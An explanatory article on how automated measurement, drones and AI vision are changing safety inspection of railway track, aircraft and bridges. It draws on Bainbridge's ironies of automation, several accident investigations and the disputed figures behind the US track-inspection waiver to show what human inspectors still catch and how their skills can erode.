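# Keeping human oversight competent after AI takes over safety inspections

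## How safety inspection works and what AI vision changes

Safety inspection is the regular examination of a structure or vehicle to find defects before they cause an accident. A defect is any condition that violates a safety standard or could lead to failure, such as a crack in an aircraft's skin, a broken rail fastening, or rails that have drifted too far apart. For most of the history of railways, aviation and bridges, inspectors have relied on visual inspection, in which a qualified person goes to the structure or vehicle and examines it by eye and with hand tools.

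Railroads, airlines and bridge owners now also gather evidence with lasers, cameras and drones. Some use AI vision systems, in which software, usually a trained neural network, marks possible defects in camera images. A few have begun to send inspectors out less often as a result. Whether that is safe depends a good deal on which parts of the inspector's job the machine does.

### One inspection, step by step

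Around 1990, analysts working for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, followed airline inspectors at six maintenance sites and wrote down what the inspectors did. One rivet check they recorded shows the whole sequence of steps in an inspection.

An aircraft inspector starts with a workcard that identifies the area to inspect. Someone may first have to strip paint, pull out seats or open panels to give the inspector access. The inspector then searches the area systematically by eye, stopping at anything odd. One card for an aircraft's tail can include several hundred rivets. At each stop, the inspector compares what they see with a remembered standard, checking, for example, whether the metal around a rivet has dished or corroded. If they find a defect, they mark the spot and write a repair sheet; otherwise, they resume the search. A mechanic drills out the bad rivet and fits a new one, and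 an inspector looks again before releasing the work. The aircraft cannot finish its check until all repairs are complete.

Track inspection follows the same order. The inspector walks the line or rides a road vehicle fitted with rail wheels. The one practical difference is that if they find a less serious defect, the railroad can often keep trains running under a "slow order", a temporary speed limit, until a crew repairs it.

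Inspections most often go wrong during searching and judging, according to *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto, 2021), a field study of aerospace inspectors. The study reports that up to half of the knowledge inspectors use is not in any written procedure. It also cites the inspection researcher Colin Drury's point that inspectors usually get no feedback on their performance while they work, so they may not know when they have missed a crack.

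Maintenance schedules compensate for some of these misses. According to the FAA analysts, planners usually set the interval so that a crack too small to see at one check will be visible at the next, while still small enough to be safe. An inspector who misses a crack that was already visible uses up that margin.

### Measuring, reading and interpreting

Three quite different technologies go by the name of automated inspection.

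Track geometry measurement is the oldest form of automated track inspection. Lasers and cameras on a rail vehicle measure the distance between the rails, their alignment, their relative height and their curvature, and software compares each number with the legal limit for that track. The vehicle doesn't have to be built for inspection. *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* (Leffler) reports that CSX, a large US freight railroad, planned to use nine unmanned boxcars alongside two traditional geometry cars and a system mounted on a locomotive. The measurements can be wrong because readings can spike where one rail crosses another, so a person has to check them.

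This equipment does not look at most track components. Larsen and Titus, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote that it finds one type of track defect and leaves 17 others, including broken rails and washouts, to human inspectors. The Association of American Railroads, the railroads' trade body, replies in *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* that problems with ballast, ties and spikes typically show up in the track geometry too. Both can be true, because a row of rotten ties may eventually let the rails spread, which changes the geometry, but an inspector on foot could have seen the rot before the rails moved.

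In remote human reading, a person inspects images instead of climbing a ladder to look directly. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* describes how Delta Air Lines does this. A drone takes a fixed set of overlapping photographs of the aircraft, and maintenance staff review every one, starting while the drone is still in the air. Software may help them review the photographs faster, but a person still searches them and judges what they show.

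With AI image interpretation, software does part of the search for defects. Suppose a drone photographs the underside of a concrete bridge. A neural network, trained on pictures in which people have outlined cracks, gives each patch of each image a score, and the system flags the patches that score above a chosen threshold. The score estimates how much a patch looks like a crack, so a water stain may score high and a crack under grime may score low. Lowering the threshold catches more cracks but also flags more stains.

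People often confuse laser measurement of track geometry with AI vision. For example, the trade body's leaflet uses the heading "How visual inspections complement AI" (possibly a misprint for ATI, automated track inspection) for a passage on how inspectors complement lasers that measure geometry. The confusion matters because proof that a laser measures rail spacing well doesn't show that a neural network can spot a missing bolt.

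### Four ways to divide the work

Any of the three can sit in very different working arrangements. The table shows who does each step as the machine's share grows.

| Step | Machine assists an inspector on site | Machine sorts images for a person to read | Machine replaces some scheduled visits | Machine replaces all scheduled visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the asset | Person | Machine | Person on the remaining visits, machine on its own runs | Machine |
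| Search | Person, with machine's findings to hand | Machine first, then person on flagged images | Person and machine, on different days | Machine |
| Judge | Person | Person | Person | Machine, or a person reading remotely |
| Record | Person | Person and software | Person and software | Software |
| Repair | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Release | Person | Person | Person | Person, or a later machine run |

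In the first arrangement, no human inspections are cut. In autumn 2026, for example, Norfolk Southern had permission to reduce in-person track inspections around Altoona, Pennsylvania, but told the Altoona Mirror that it was using automated inspection only as a supplement (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026).

Sorting can leave some pictures checked only by AI. Donecle, a French drone maker, hopes its AI will eventually remove perhaps 500 "easy" pictures out of 1,000 taken of a large aircraft, leaving technicians the harder ones. Delta's system doesn't go this far, because its staff read everything.

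The US track waiver of December 2025 is the leading example of the third arrangement. Under the waiver, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the rail regulator, lets a railroad do one visual inspection a week instead of two where it measures track geometry at least monthly.

Inspectors mostly do not yet rely on AI to replace all scheduled visits and send a person only when it flags something. According to Aviation Week, Europe's aviation regulator does not expect AI that humans cannot override until around 2035 to 2050.

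### How far this had gone by late 2026

Railroads have gone furthest in cutting inspection visits. Union Pacific and BNSF, two of the largest US freight railroads, started under the waiver in March and April 2026. The track workers' union, BMWED, says it has confirmation that both cut visual inspections to once a week on the track then covered. CSX was due to follow in July, which by the union's count would bring nearly a third of the track miles of the largest US railroads under the waiver. Norfolk Southern received permission in August. The waiver depends on measurements of track geometry, not on the AI vision systems that photograph rails and fastenings.

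In aviation, drones are changing how inspectors see the aircraft. Delta won acceptance for drone inspections in early 2024, and airlines in Europe and South America also use drones. *Japão testa drones autônomos para inspeção de aviões* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that Japan Airlines was testing autonomous drones in September 2026 for external checks, including checks for lightning damage. When Aviation Week surveyed the field in 2025, approvals still required people to look at the photographs, and Donecle's chief executive did not expect AI to be qualified to complete inspection tasks until about 2028.

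Bridge inspection is harder to summarize because thousands of owners run their own programs. Inspectors usually use drones during their visits, to photograph places they would otherwise need a rope, a boat or a bucket truck to reach.

### Detection rate, false alarms and prevalence

Comparisons of human and machine inspection depend on a few terms. The detection rate is the share of existing defects that an inspection finds. A false alarm is a report of a defect where there is none. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that have the defect. Unaided detection is how well an inspector finds defects without the machine's help. It has to be tested separately because an inspector's results with the machine don't show what that inspector would find if the machine failed.

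The table gives an example with 100,000 items. The machine's 98% detection rate and 2% false alarm rate are a best case from a 2012 review cited by Cabour and colleagues, with the 2% taken here as a share of the sound items. The inspector's 75% detection rate is based on the same review's figure of 20 to 30% for human error in visual inspection. The inspector's false alarm rate, 1% of sound items, is invented.

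| | Machine, prevalence 1% | Machine, prevalence 0.1% | Unaided inspector, prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Defects found | 980 | 98 | 75 |
| Defects missed | 20 | 2 | 25 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 1,998 | 999 |
| Share of reports that are real defects | 33% | 5% | 7% |

These figures are old and don't show how well systems on sale today perform, but the arithmetic still holds. When defects become ten times rarer, the share of the same machine's reports that are correct falls from one in three to one in 21, and the person checking them spends nearly all their time dismissing false alarms. If that person wrongly dismisses one real defect in ten, the combined detection rate falls from 98% to about 88%. An overall rate can also mislead, because a machine could reach 98% by finding every defect of the common kinds and none of a rare, dangerous kind.

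### The case for automation

If an unaided inspector misses a quarter of defects, adding a second, independent inspection with the same miss rate would raise the share found from 75% to about 94%. In practice, misses are not independent, since a person who overlooks a crack behind a bracket is likely to miss it again. A machine that fails in different ways from a person comes closer to an independent second inspection than the same person looking again. Extra inspections also cost less once the equipment rides on ordinary trains. The Association of American Railroads expects such systems to cover hundreds of thousands of track miles a year with less need to hold up traffic.

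Machines also detect changes too small for people to see. Geometry systems measure the track under the weight of a train, which an inspector on foot cannot do, and repeated runs over the same mile can reveal a slow drift. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reports a two-year railroad test in which manual inspection found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while the technology combined with fewer visual inspections found 4.54. The gap is so large that these figures almost certainly cover only geometry defects. BMWED's tally of the first waiver reports, which covers all defects, shows people finding many times more than the machines. In aviation, Donecle's chief executive says AI is better than inspectors at spotting small cracks and lightning strikes, while technicians are better at spotting the unexpected. That is plausible, but Donecle has a commercial interest in the claim.

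Using machines for inspection can also make the work safer, even if they are no better at finding defects. Slips and falls are the largest source of injury to railroad employees, according to the trade body's reading of federal data, and inspection vehicles also face risks at road crossings. Drones keep aircraft technicians off high platforms. On bridges, they can reduce the time inspectors spend on ropes or beside moving traffic.

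Delta says a drone can photograph a single-aisle airliner in under 90 minutes, while a manual inspection takes about 16 hours on average. But the 90 minutes doesn't include examining the photographs. Mainblades, the Dutch company that supplies Delta's drones, says users spend 20 to 30 seconds on each one, so a set of 800 would take one person roughly four and a half to six and a half hours. Those hours create commercial pressure to let AI discard pictures. Delta shortens the wait by examining photographs while the drone is still flying.

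### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic warning about arrangements like these. It is about industrial process control, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

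Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Taking over from an automated system is also hard, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and this kind of knowledge develops only through practice with feedback. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on a normal day. The first people to supervise a new system can draw on what they learned doing the job by hand, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

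Nobody has to take over a bridge survey within seconds, and the fine manual control that worried Bainbridge matters little to someone looking for cracks. But the points about attention and practice apply well to inspection. Reading 2,096 machine reports to find 98 real defects is close to the task in those experiments, and an inspector who makes half as many visits gets less practice in a job that already gives little feedback. Leaders of the track workers' union say in The Gazette that inspectors who are out twice a week know their territory intimately and notice subtle changes. The leaders have jobs to protect, but they describe the same mechanism as Bainbridge. Her paper did not measure inspectors, so it cannot show how much skill they lose or how fast.

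Bainbridge also asked who notices when the alarm system itself stops working, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An inspection machine can easily have a silent failure instead, in which it misses defects, or fails to inspect at all, without giving any sign of it. For example, it may produce a clean report because the lens is dirty or because the training pictures didn't include a certain kind of crack. Strauch's later review, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, called the problems Bainbridge raised "still unresolved". To keep operators' skills alive, Bainbridge suggested giving them a short spell of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. The nearest equivalent for a track inspector would be to keep walking some of the line that the machine already covers.

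## Accidents in which defects went unnoticed or unread

Bainbridge reasoned from control rooms, but accident investigators can study inspection directly by checking whether the defect already showed in the last photograph, reading or worksheet. In the seven cases below, there was some sign of trouble before the accident, but people missed it, misjudged it or got the warning too late.

None of these investigations blamed an accident on replacing human inspectors with AI vision. The closest case is a 2024 derailment at Audenshaw, near Manchester, where a train fitted with cameras had taken over the most basic track patrols. The other evidence comes from similar arrangements, such as people reading machine-made images or receiving alarms at a desk. After the January 2026 derailment at Adamuz, in southern Spain, the Spanish investigators' first hypothesis was that a rail had broken before the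 train reached it. This raises questions about rail inspection but is not a finding about automation.

These cases can show where an inspection process tends to fail, but not how often AI-led inspection would fail or whether it would fail more often than human inspection. Accident reports are a biased sample because a cracked part that an inspector correctly rejects doesn't lead to a report.

### The Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis

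The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi between Memphis, Tennessee, and West Memphis, Arkansas. Its two main spans are arches 900 feet long. A hollow steel girder along each side of a span keeps the feet of the arch from spreading, as a string holds a bow. Engineers call such a girder "fracture-critical" because they expect the span to fall if it breaks.

On May 11, 2021, inspectors from Michael Baker International, an engineering contractor, were checking the cables that hang from the arches when they saw that one of these girders had cracked more than halfway through. They called 911, and the authorities stopped traffic within hours. The bridge stayed shut until August, and the emergency repairs cost about $10 million.

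*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) traced the crack to two weld repairs that the fabricator made before the bridge opened in about 1973. Hydrogen in the repaired metal opened two cracks inside the plate, one of them eight inches long and nearly as deep as the plate was thick. They stayed the same size for years, then spread in three sudden steps. The second step broke through the outer face of the girder, where anyone close enough could see it. The third, some time after May 2019, ran up through the top. By then, the stress in the remaining steel from the weight of the bridge alone had risen from about 40,000 to 88,000 pounds per square inch. The steel's tested strength was at least 110,000.

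The first known chance to find the cracks came in 1982, when Tennessee had a contractor test the bridge's welds with ultrasound. The contractor found a one-inch flaw in this weld and recorded it as acceptable, but missed the two much larger cracks a few inches away. Tennessee's head of structures told UALR Public Radio (*How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge*, 2022) that the testers had probably covered only the width of a normal weld, not knowing that repairs had made this one wider, but that nobody knows for certain.

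In 2011 the Federal Highway Administration advised states to test the welds on bridges made of this kind of steel, unless they had already done so. The 1982 test of the I-40 bridge counted even though it had missed the defect, so nobody repeated it. In this case a flawed inspection was worse than none, because without it the 2011 advice would have applied to the bridge.

Visual inspection also failed, although inspectors were supposed to get within arm's reach of the girder every year. A photograph that a kayaker took in 2016 from the river, 120 feet below, appears to show the crack, but no inspection from 2016 to 2020 reported it. The Arkansas Department of Transportation, which was responsible for inspections, dismissed the inspector who led the team in 2019 and 2020. It later acknowledged that a different inspector had examined the girder in 2018 and also missed the crack.

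Working conditions help explain how that could happen. According to the department's internal review, as reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, managers rotated the lead inspector on paper but let the same person examine the same arch spans in four of the five years. The written procedure for inspecting the bridge was about 200 words long. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reports that the dismissed inspector said safety concerns about the access equipment had kept him from spotting the crack, a claim the department rejected. Either way, a record of an arm's-length inspection does not prove that the inspector got that close to the girder.

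The drone footage is the part of this case that matters most for automated inspection. Michael Baker flew a drone at the bridge in May 2019, two years before the closure, and the crack is visible in the video. The Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT, 2021) explained that the firm was inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge at the time, not the steel below. Santosuosso and colleagues reproduce the frame but do not explain how people overlooked the crack. Michael Baker had hired them to explain why the metal broke.

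Software that searched every frame for cracks might have caught this one, so the case partly supports using AI vision. But people would still have had to decide to run it on footage collected for another purpose, and then read the result. The department's remedies included both more drones and a professional engineer on site for inspections of major bridges.

### Two engine failures on United Airlines

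In 2018 and 2021, fan blades broke in flight on two United Airlines Boeing 777s. In both cases an inspector had earlier looked at an image of the crack and passed the blade.

The engines were Pratt & Whitney PW4077s, which have hollow titanium fan blades about 40 inches long. The cracks began on the inner wall of the hollow, where nobody could see them from outside. Pratt & Whitney looked for such cracks with thermal acoustic imaging. A machine vibrates the blade with sound, which makes the faces of any crack rub together and warm up, and a thermal sensor picks up the heat on the surface. A computer processes the images, and an inspector decides from these images what each warm spot means. If the inspector cannot tell, the options include painting and scanning the blade again, or sending it to an engineer who can order ultrasonic or X-ray tests.

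On February 13, 2018, a blade broke on United flight 1175 about 120 miles from Honolulu, and the engine lost most of its inlet and outer covers. The crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reviewed the blade's records. According to its *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021), an image from 2010 showed a small warm spot where the crack began, and an image from 2015 showed a larger one in the same place. Both times the inspector blamed a flaw in the paint that the inspection process requires. A paint flaw that returned larger in the same place should have looked odd, but an inspector could notice this only by comparing the two images.

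The NTSB's explanation centers on how Pratt & Whitney trained its inspectors. The two inspectors, who worked different shifts, each had about 40 hours of on-the-job training, and the one who passed the blade in 2015 had learned from the other. By comparison, certification in ultrasonic inspection takes 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practice. Pratt & Whitney did not have to meet such a standard because it classed thermal acoustic imaging as a "new and emerging technology". It still classed it that way in 2018, about 13 years and more than 9,000 blades after it began using the technique. The company offered a training course but kept both inspectors out of it so that they could clear a backlog.

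The inspectors also lacked the feedback that Drury found missing from inspection generally. When they rejected a blade, it went to an engineer, and they never heard whether they had been right. The NTSB included the lack of training in its statement of probable cause and named the lack of feedback as a contributing factor. As happened with thermal images, a company that buys an AI vision system could treat reading its output as too new to need a qualification.

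On February 20, 2021, a blade broke on United flight 328 about five minutes after takeoff from Denver. The engine caught fire and pieces of its casing fell on a suburb, but nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes several faint spots in the blade's 2016 inspection images, including two in the area where the crack started. The inspection staff took them for camera noise or loose dirt inside the blade. The criteria at the time called for a second scan of the blade or a team review of the images, but the NTSB found no record of either.

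Fortune's *Jet engine that broke apart on United flight not adequately inspected* (2023) credits software with finding the two spots, which would mean that a person wrongly overruled a machine. The NTSB's analysis attributes the discovery only to the "inspection imagery", so it is safer not to rely on that interpretation.

After the Honolulu failure, Pratt & Whitney re-examined its images of all 9,606 blades of this type that it had inspected. The reviewers had just learned that a spot dismissed as paint could be a crack, yet they looked at the 2016 images of this blade and passed it again. The second reading was far from independent of the first, since both relied on the same faint image.

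Pratt & Whitney later developed an ultrasonic test that can find cracks too small for thermal imaging. The NTSB also faulted the time between inspections. The company required an inspection every 6,500 flights, and this blade failed 2,979 flights after its last one. Once such cracks are big enough to detect, they grow at a fairly predictable rate, so more frequent inspections give inspectors several chances to catch each one. The blades now get a thermal inspection every 1,000 flights and an ultrasonic one every 275.

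### The overheated bearing at East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, a wheel bearing failed on a Norfolk Southern freight train at East Palestine, Ohio, and 38 cars derailed, some carrying hazardous chemicals. Trackside detectors had measured the bearing's temperature three times in roughly the preceding 30 miles, so nobody had to interpret a picture.

The first detector measured the bearing at 38°F above air temperature. The second, about 11 miles on, measured it at 103°F above. The third, about 19 miles after that, measured it at 253°F above and sounded an alarm in the cab. Norfolk Southern's rules required crews to stop and inspect a bearing at 170°F above air temperature, and to remove the car from the train if the bearing was more than 200°F above. The second reading was below both limits, so the crew did not know about the problem until the third. They were already slowing the train when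 it derailed.

The second reading triggered a low-priority alert to the railroad's help desk, but the only analyst on duty there did not act on it before the derailment. The NTSB concluded in 2024 that detectors of this type tend to understate how hot a failing bearing is. This tendency, together with the railroad's procedures and the distance between detectors, left the crew without enough warning to stop.

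The right alarm threshold depended on the detector spacing. Letting a train continue after a reading of 103°F is reasonable if another detector will check the bearing in a couple of miles, but much less so if the next one is 19 miles away. The same applies to AI vision systems. If the software doesn't flag a doubtful patch, nobody may look at it until the next run, so the score that triggers a flag should depend on how soon that run comes and how fast the defect can grow.

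The low-priority alert was meant to provide a second layer of protection for readings that were worrying but not critical, but it depended on one person noticing the right message in time. A review desk could be designed with the same weakness.

### Three derailments on track that people had inspected

Sending someone to look might not have prevented these accidents. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) has investigated three recent derailments in which people had inspected the track, but the rails still spread apart under a train. Railroads judge their machines against human inspection, and these derailments show how imperfect that baseline can be.

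The table compares the last inspections before each accident. It draws on RAIB's *Freight train derailment at Eastleigh, Hampshire* (2021), *Derailment of a freight train at Audenshaw, Greater Manchester* (2025) and *Derailment at Hopetown Junction, Darlington, 31 January 2026* (2026).

| | Eastleigh, January 2020 | Hopetown Junction, January 2026 | Audenshaw, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Rail fastenings broken inside the concrete | Rotten sleepers (ties) and insecure fastenings | Screws broken inside the timber |
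| Basic visual check | On foot every two weeks; no fault noted | On foot the day before; no defects noted at the spot | Camera train nine days before; flagged missing rail clips but not screws |
| Last supervisor's inspection | Six weeks before; no fault noted | Six weeks before; no new faults | Under three months before; no broken screws found |
| Distance between the rails under a train's weight | Measurement train passed but did not record this spot | Not measured | Measured nine days before; wide, but not enough to require repair |

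RAIB concluded that the required visual inspections at Eastleigh would not have found the broken iron fastenings. The fastenings had snapped about an inch below the concrete surface, and clips and grout held many of the broken pieces in place, so they looked the same as sound ones. Six in a row had probably failed before the train arrived, some of them months earlier.

Network Rail, which owns the track, had found similar failures in fastenings of this design in 2015 and 2016. It decided that cracks in the concrete were the warning sign and told staff to look for them. Tests after the derailment showed that the cracks were shallow and probably had no effect on the fastenings. More careful inspection would not have helped much, because staff had been told to look for the wrong sign.

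RAIB thought the rails were already moving too far apart under load, and that a measurement train would have detected this. One ran over the crossover, but nobody had programmed it to record there. This is a simple kind of silent failure, since a manager who knew the train had passed could easily assume it had measured the track. A camera on a passenger train recorded three missing fastenings about 12 minutes before the derailment. Two track workers also noticed them, but had to get clear of the approaching freight train before they could look more closely.

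The defects at Hopetown Junction were much easier to see. After a chartered passenger train derailed there, RAIB found split and decaying sleepers, with wear marks where the iron chairs holding the rail had been sliding sideways. Inspectors had walked this track every two weeks. On each of their last five record sheets, they had written either "no new defects found" or "no actionable defects found". The first phrase could be accurate even for track in terrible condition, if the same defects were there at the previous inspection.

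A more senior person, the local track engineer, had to confirm that the track was fit for passengers. The engineer was in the first week of the job when the request to run the train arrived, and no procedure explained how to decide. The engineer walked the crossover and noticed that some sleepers were in poor condition, but judged that the fastenings were tight and the train could run safely. The team had brought a trolley that measures track geometry, but its battery ran out before they could use it on the points. They measured by hand instead, without a train's weight on the rails, and found nothing that required action.

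The failure at Hopetown Junction came in judging the defect, after the search had found it. A measurement under load might have changed the decision, but better pictures of the sleepers would not necessarily have done so.

The Audenshaw accident comes closest to a machine replacing a human check. Network Rail had replaced patrollers' basic visual inspections with a train that photographs the track and software that matches patterns in the images. RAIB does not say whether the software uses a neural network. Supervisors and engineers still inspected the track on foot, but less often than the train ran.

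The derailment happened on a small bridge where the rails sat on long timbers. Two screws held each of the iron plates under the rails, and these screws were breaking from metal fatigue. Nine days before the accident, the camera train crossed the bridge. Its software correctly reported missing rail clips but was not set up to find missing or displaced screws. As with the drone at Memphis, the camera had captured the evidence. When investigators examined the same photographs afterwards, they found that some screws were missing and others had risen out of place.

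RAIB does not blame the switch from patrollers to cameras. A patroller could also have seen only the screws that had visibly moved, and by then a derailment might have been close. Some of the broken screws were wedged so tightly that investigators needed a spanner to remove them. RAIB concluded that the only reliable way to find a broken screw was to check it with a hand tool, and no rule required this. A supervisor's detailed inspection in June 2024 reported no broken screws.

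The accident at Audenshaw does not, however, show that the patrols were worthless. People had found broken screws at this end of the bridge in December 2020 and August 2023, although both times the track was already close to derailing a train. Displaced screws were visible in the photographs, so a patroller crossing the bridge in the final nine days might have noticed them.

Findings also failed to reach the people who needed them. Bridge examiners photographed the broken screws in 2020, but they kept their records in a different computer system from the track team's. In 2023 a track supervisor wrote that screws had "again sheared off", and a manager signed the report, but nobody investigated why they kept breaking. The supervisor who inspected the bridge in 2024 was new and did not know the history. The new managers had distrusted the old electronic records and removed some of them. Some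 paper records later turned up in filing cabinets in a shipping container.

The machine's reports did not make up for this. From February 2024, its monthly reports repeatedly listed ineffective clips at the far end of the same bridge. For years, staff had dealt with loose clips by fitting twice as many, which RAIB calculated made the screws break sooner. The reports were accurate about the clips, but someone still had to ask why the same fault kept recurring.

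After the derailment, Network Rail began checking similar track by hand. By the end of February 2025 it had inspected 198 sites and found loose or broken screws at 12 of them, including one site with 40 defective screws out of 360. It is also investigating whether software could recognize a loose screw from marks that show when it has moved. RAIB is cautious about relying on cameras for this. Any displaced screw the software recognized would already have failed, and it would be very hard to predict how long it would take for enough other screws to fail that a train would derail.

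## Listing which defects people and machines can each find

At Audenshaw, nobody had set up the camera train's software to find missing screws. Before an organization cuts any inspections, it can find gaps like this by listing every type of defect the existing inspection should catch and recording whether the machine can detect each one, whether a person can, and how quickly the defect becomes dangerous.

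The list can start with the safety rules, but they don't cover everything inspectors do. Cabour and colleagues report that up to half of what inspectors know is in no written procedure. If so, whoever compiles the list will also have to go out with inspectors and read old repair records. Some of the work may not concern track defects. For example, opponents of the US waiver told the Federal Railroad Administration that it could affect how track inspectors and signal workers collaborate.

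The list often needs more than a yes or no for each defect. The lasers pick up rotten ties only once the rails spread, so the list should record these as a late detection. What people can find depends on how they inspect, since someone on foot can see defects that someone in a moving truck cannot.

How fast a defect grows determines the longest safe gap between inspections. A monthly check may be fine for a tie that takes years to rot, but it is no protection against a boulder on the line, however good the equipment.

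### An example list for railroad track

The table covers ten track defects. The entries for people and machines draw on the regulator's reports and on statements from both sides of the US dispute. The speeds are illustrative, because actual speeds depend on traffic, weather and the condition of the surrounding track.

| Defect | Track geometry measurement | Visual inspection | AI vision or another machine | How quickly it can become dangerous |
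|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rails too far apart (gauge) | Yes | Yes, with a hand gauge, but not under a train's weight | Not needed | Weeks to months |
| Rails out of line (alignment) | Yes | Larger deviations | Not needed | Weeks to months, or hours in extreme heat |
| Fastening visibly broken or missing | Late, when the rails move | Yes | Yes, for parts it is set up to find | Months, or sooner if several fail together |
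| Fastening broken out of sight (**neither finds the break**) | Late, when the rails move | Not by eye; sometimes with a hand tool | No | Hard to predict |
| Rotten or split ties | Late, when the rails move | Yes, if the damage shows | Surface damage | Months to years |
| Dirty or missing ballast | Late, when the track sinks | At the surface | Radar can find problems underneath | Months |
| Worn or damaged switch parts | Few of them | Yes, best on foot | Some visible parts | Weeks to months, or at once if a part breaks |
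| Blocked drain or failing culvert | Late, when the track sinks | Yes, if visible from the track | Possibly, from trackside images | Slowly, then within hours in heavy rain |
| Obstruction on the line | No | Only if it is there at the time | Only if it is there at the time | At once |
| Crack inside a rail (**neither finds it**) | No | No | Yes, ultrasound | Months, then at once if the rail breaks |

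US railroads already have to run separate automated tests for cracks inside rails. But keeping the old number of visual inspections would not reveal fastenings that have broken out of sight, so the railroad would have to add a different check, such as testing the fastenings by hand.

The last column also bears on one of the railroads' arguments for the waiver. *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025), written for the railroads' association, argues that two visual inspections a month would be enough for conditions the lasers cannot detect because these are "slower growth in nature". That is reasonable for rotting ties, but not for obstructions or washouts. The rules provide some protection by requiring special inspections after floods, fires and severe storms, but a culvert can fail without a storm bad enough to prompt one.

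Switches need particular care because the machine may not measure all of the track there. The US waiver does not require monthly laser runs over crossovers or the diverging routes at switches, and the derailments at Eastleigh and Hopetown Junction both involved crossovers.

### Tracing three competing figures

The two sides of the US dispute quote three figures that can all be true because they count different things. The railroads' association says that in one test machines found 200 times more defects than people did. The track workers' union, BMWED, says that the machines cannot detect 74% of defects, and that people found 7.9 times more defects in the first month of reduced inspections.

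The 200-to-1 ratio counts track geometry defects, according to *AAR seeks FRA permission to scale back visual track inspections* (Stephens, 2025). The Association of American Railroads gives the figure in its leaflet without specifying a type of defect. The figure in Gordon's petition comes from an opinion by the Fifth Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, which didn't specify the type either. The court was describing a test by BNSF on about 1,350 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming, and it attributed the finding to the regulator.

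BNSF's own figures fit that reading. According to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*, the railroad told the regulator that automated systems found 99.5% of the geometry defects identified on its network in 2019. It also said the geometry cars had covered 97% fewer miles than its inspectors, so the machines didn't find more geometry defects simply by inspecting more track. But the 99.5% figure leaves out defects in ties, bolts, drains and everything else the lasers don't measure.

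The 74% figure is a share of defect types, not of the defects on real track. In *Written Testimony of Tony Cardwell*, Cardwell (2025), the union's president, told Congress that geometry accounts for six of the 23 types of defect that inspectors must check for, which leaves 17, or 74%. Merging or splitting types would change the percentage. SMART-TD (2025), another rail union, quotes Cardwell as giving 27 types and 73% at the same hearing.

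On its website, BMWED turns the figure into a different claim, that the machines are not designed to detect 74% of the defects inspectors identify. The share is much higher in the union's own tally of records that BNSF filed before it cut inspections under the waiver. People had found 7,142 defects, of which only 156 concerned geometry, and the lasers could not detect the other 98%.

The 7.9-to-1 ratio comes from BMWED's letter to Congress, *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026). The union counted about 3,573 defects found by people and 454 found by machines in the first monthly reports from BNSF and Union Pacific. The count includes every type of defect that people reported, but the machines could add only geometry defects to it.

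The union's website gives different totals for the first month. It lists 2,560 human finds and 157 machine finds on BNSF's southern territory, and about 610 and 90 on Union Pacific, for a total of about 3,170 to 247, or nearly 13 to one. The union does not explain the difference. People found many more defects in total on either count, but 7.9 should not be treated as exact. The better source is the railroads' monthly reports in docket FRA-2025-0059, which must list each defect's type, its location, and whether a machine or a person found it.

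An invented example shows how all three figures could be true of the same track. Suppose that in one month the machine finds 200 geometry defects, while inspectors find one geometry defect and 1,579 others, such as loose bolts and rotten ties. The machine has found 200 times as many geometry defects as the inspectors, the inspectors have found 7.9 times as many defects overall, and the machine still cannot detect 17 of the 23 defect types.

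### Like-for-like comparisons

Real results are less lopsided when the comparison covers geometry alone. In the records filed before the waiver took effect, BMWED counts 719 machine finds on BNSF against 156 geometry defects that people found, or 4.6 to one, and 35 against 16 on Union Pacific. Both ratios are far below 200 to one. One possible reason is that years of measurement had already led the railroads to repair much of the bad geometry.

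On BNSF, the machine found more defects in total but, by the union's count, fewer of the worst ones. The regulator separately counts "multiclass" defects, where the geometry is so poor that trains must slow by at least two speed classes. The union counts at least 42 of these among the human finds and 10 among the machine's. Perhaps inspectors passed more often than the machine and so reached fast-growing defects first.

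A defect is usually credited to whichever inspection reaches it first, so the number of passes affects the results. When the Federal Railroad Administration (2018) approved BNSF's test, the plan was to run geometry cars about once a week. Under the 2025 waiver, a railroad can run them once a month while people inspect weekly, so people may have four chances to find a new defect before a geometry car passes over it. Repeated passes can also inflate the number of defects reported. BMWED says the railroads' records show machines reporting the same unrepaired defects on more than one run.

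The union also points out that inspectors found defects on track the machines had already measured, and treats this as evidence against the claim that machines find defects earlier. It might be, if the lasers missed bad geometry, but the inspectors might instead have found cracked ties that the lasers could not detect, or defects that developed after the machines passed. Distinguishing these cases requires the type of each defect and the dates of both inspections.

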